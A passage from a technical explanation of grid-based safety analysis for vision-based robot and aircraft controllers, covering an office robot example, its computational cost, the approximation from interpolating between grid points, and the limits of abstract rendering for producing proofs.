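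The second example is a wheeled robot in an office, with a modified ResNet-50 that takes 224 × 224 colour images as input. The five-dimensional state consists of the robot's two position coordinates, its heading and two speeds. The grid has 51 points for each position coordinate and 21 for each of the other variables, about 24 million in total. The analysis took 6.5 days, including six days of rendering images and running the network. The failures it found include attempts to drive through gaps that were too narrow and a collision with a glass door.

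The network is much larger than those in the closed-loop proofs, and the method can treat it as a black box. But the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 points per variable, as in the aircraft example, the robot's grid would have 10.5 billion points, and rendering alone would take about seven years.

The result is also approximate, because the method computes the command only at the grid points and interpolates between them. Neighbouring points are 22 cm apart across the runway, 1.5 metres apart along it and 0.56° apart in heading. If the network misreads a marking only from a narrow strip between two points, the map may show that strip as safe. Engineers can confirm a reported failure by simulating it, but they cannot confirm in the same way that a region is free of failures.

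Turning the map into a proof would require bounds on the controller's command over each whole grid cell and on the numerical solver's error. Abstract rendering could supply the image bounds needed to bound the command, but probably not at this cell size. AbstractSplat's bounds for the airport scene were already very loose for a rotation about a tenth of the grid's heading spacing.
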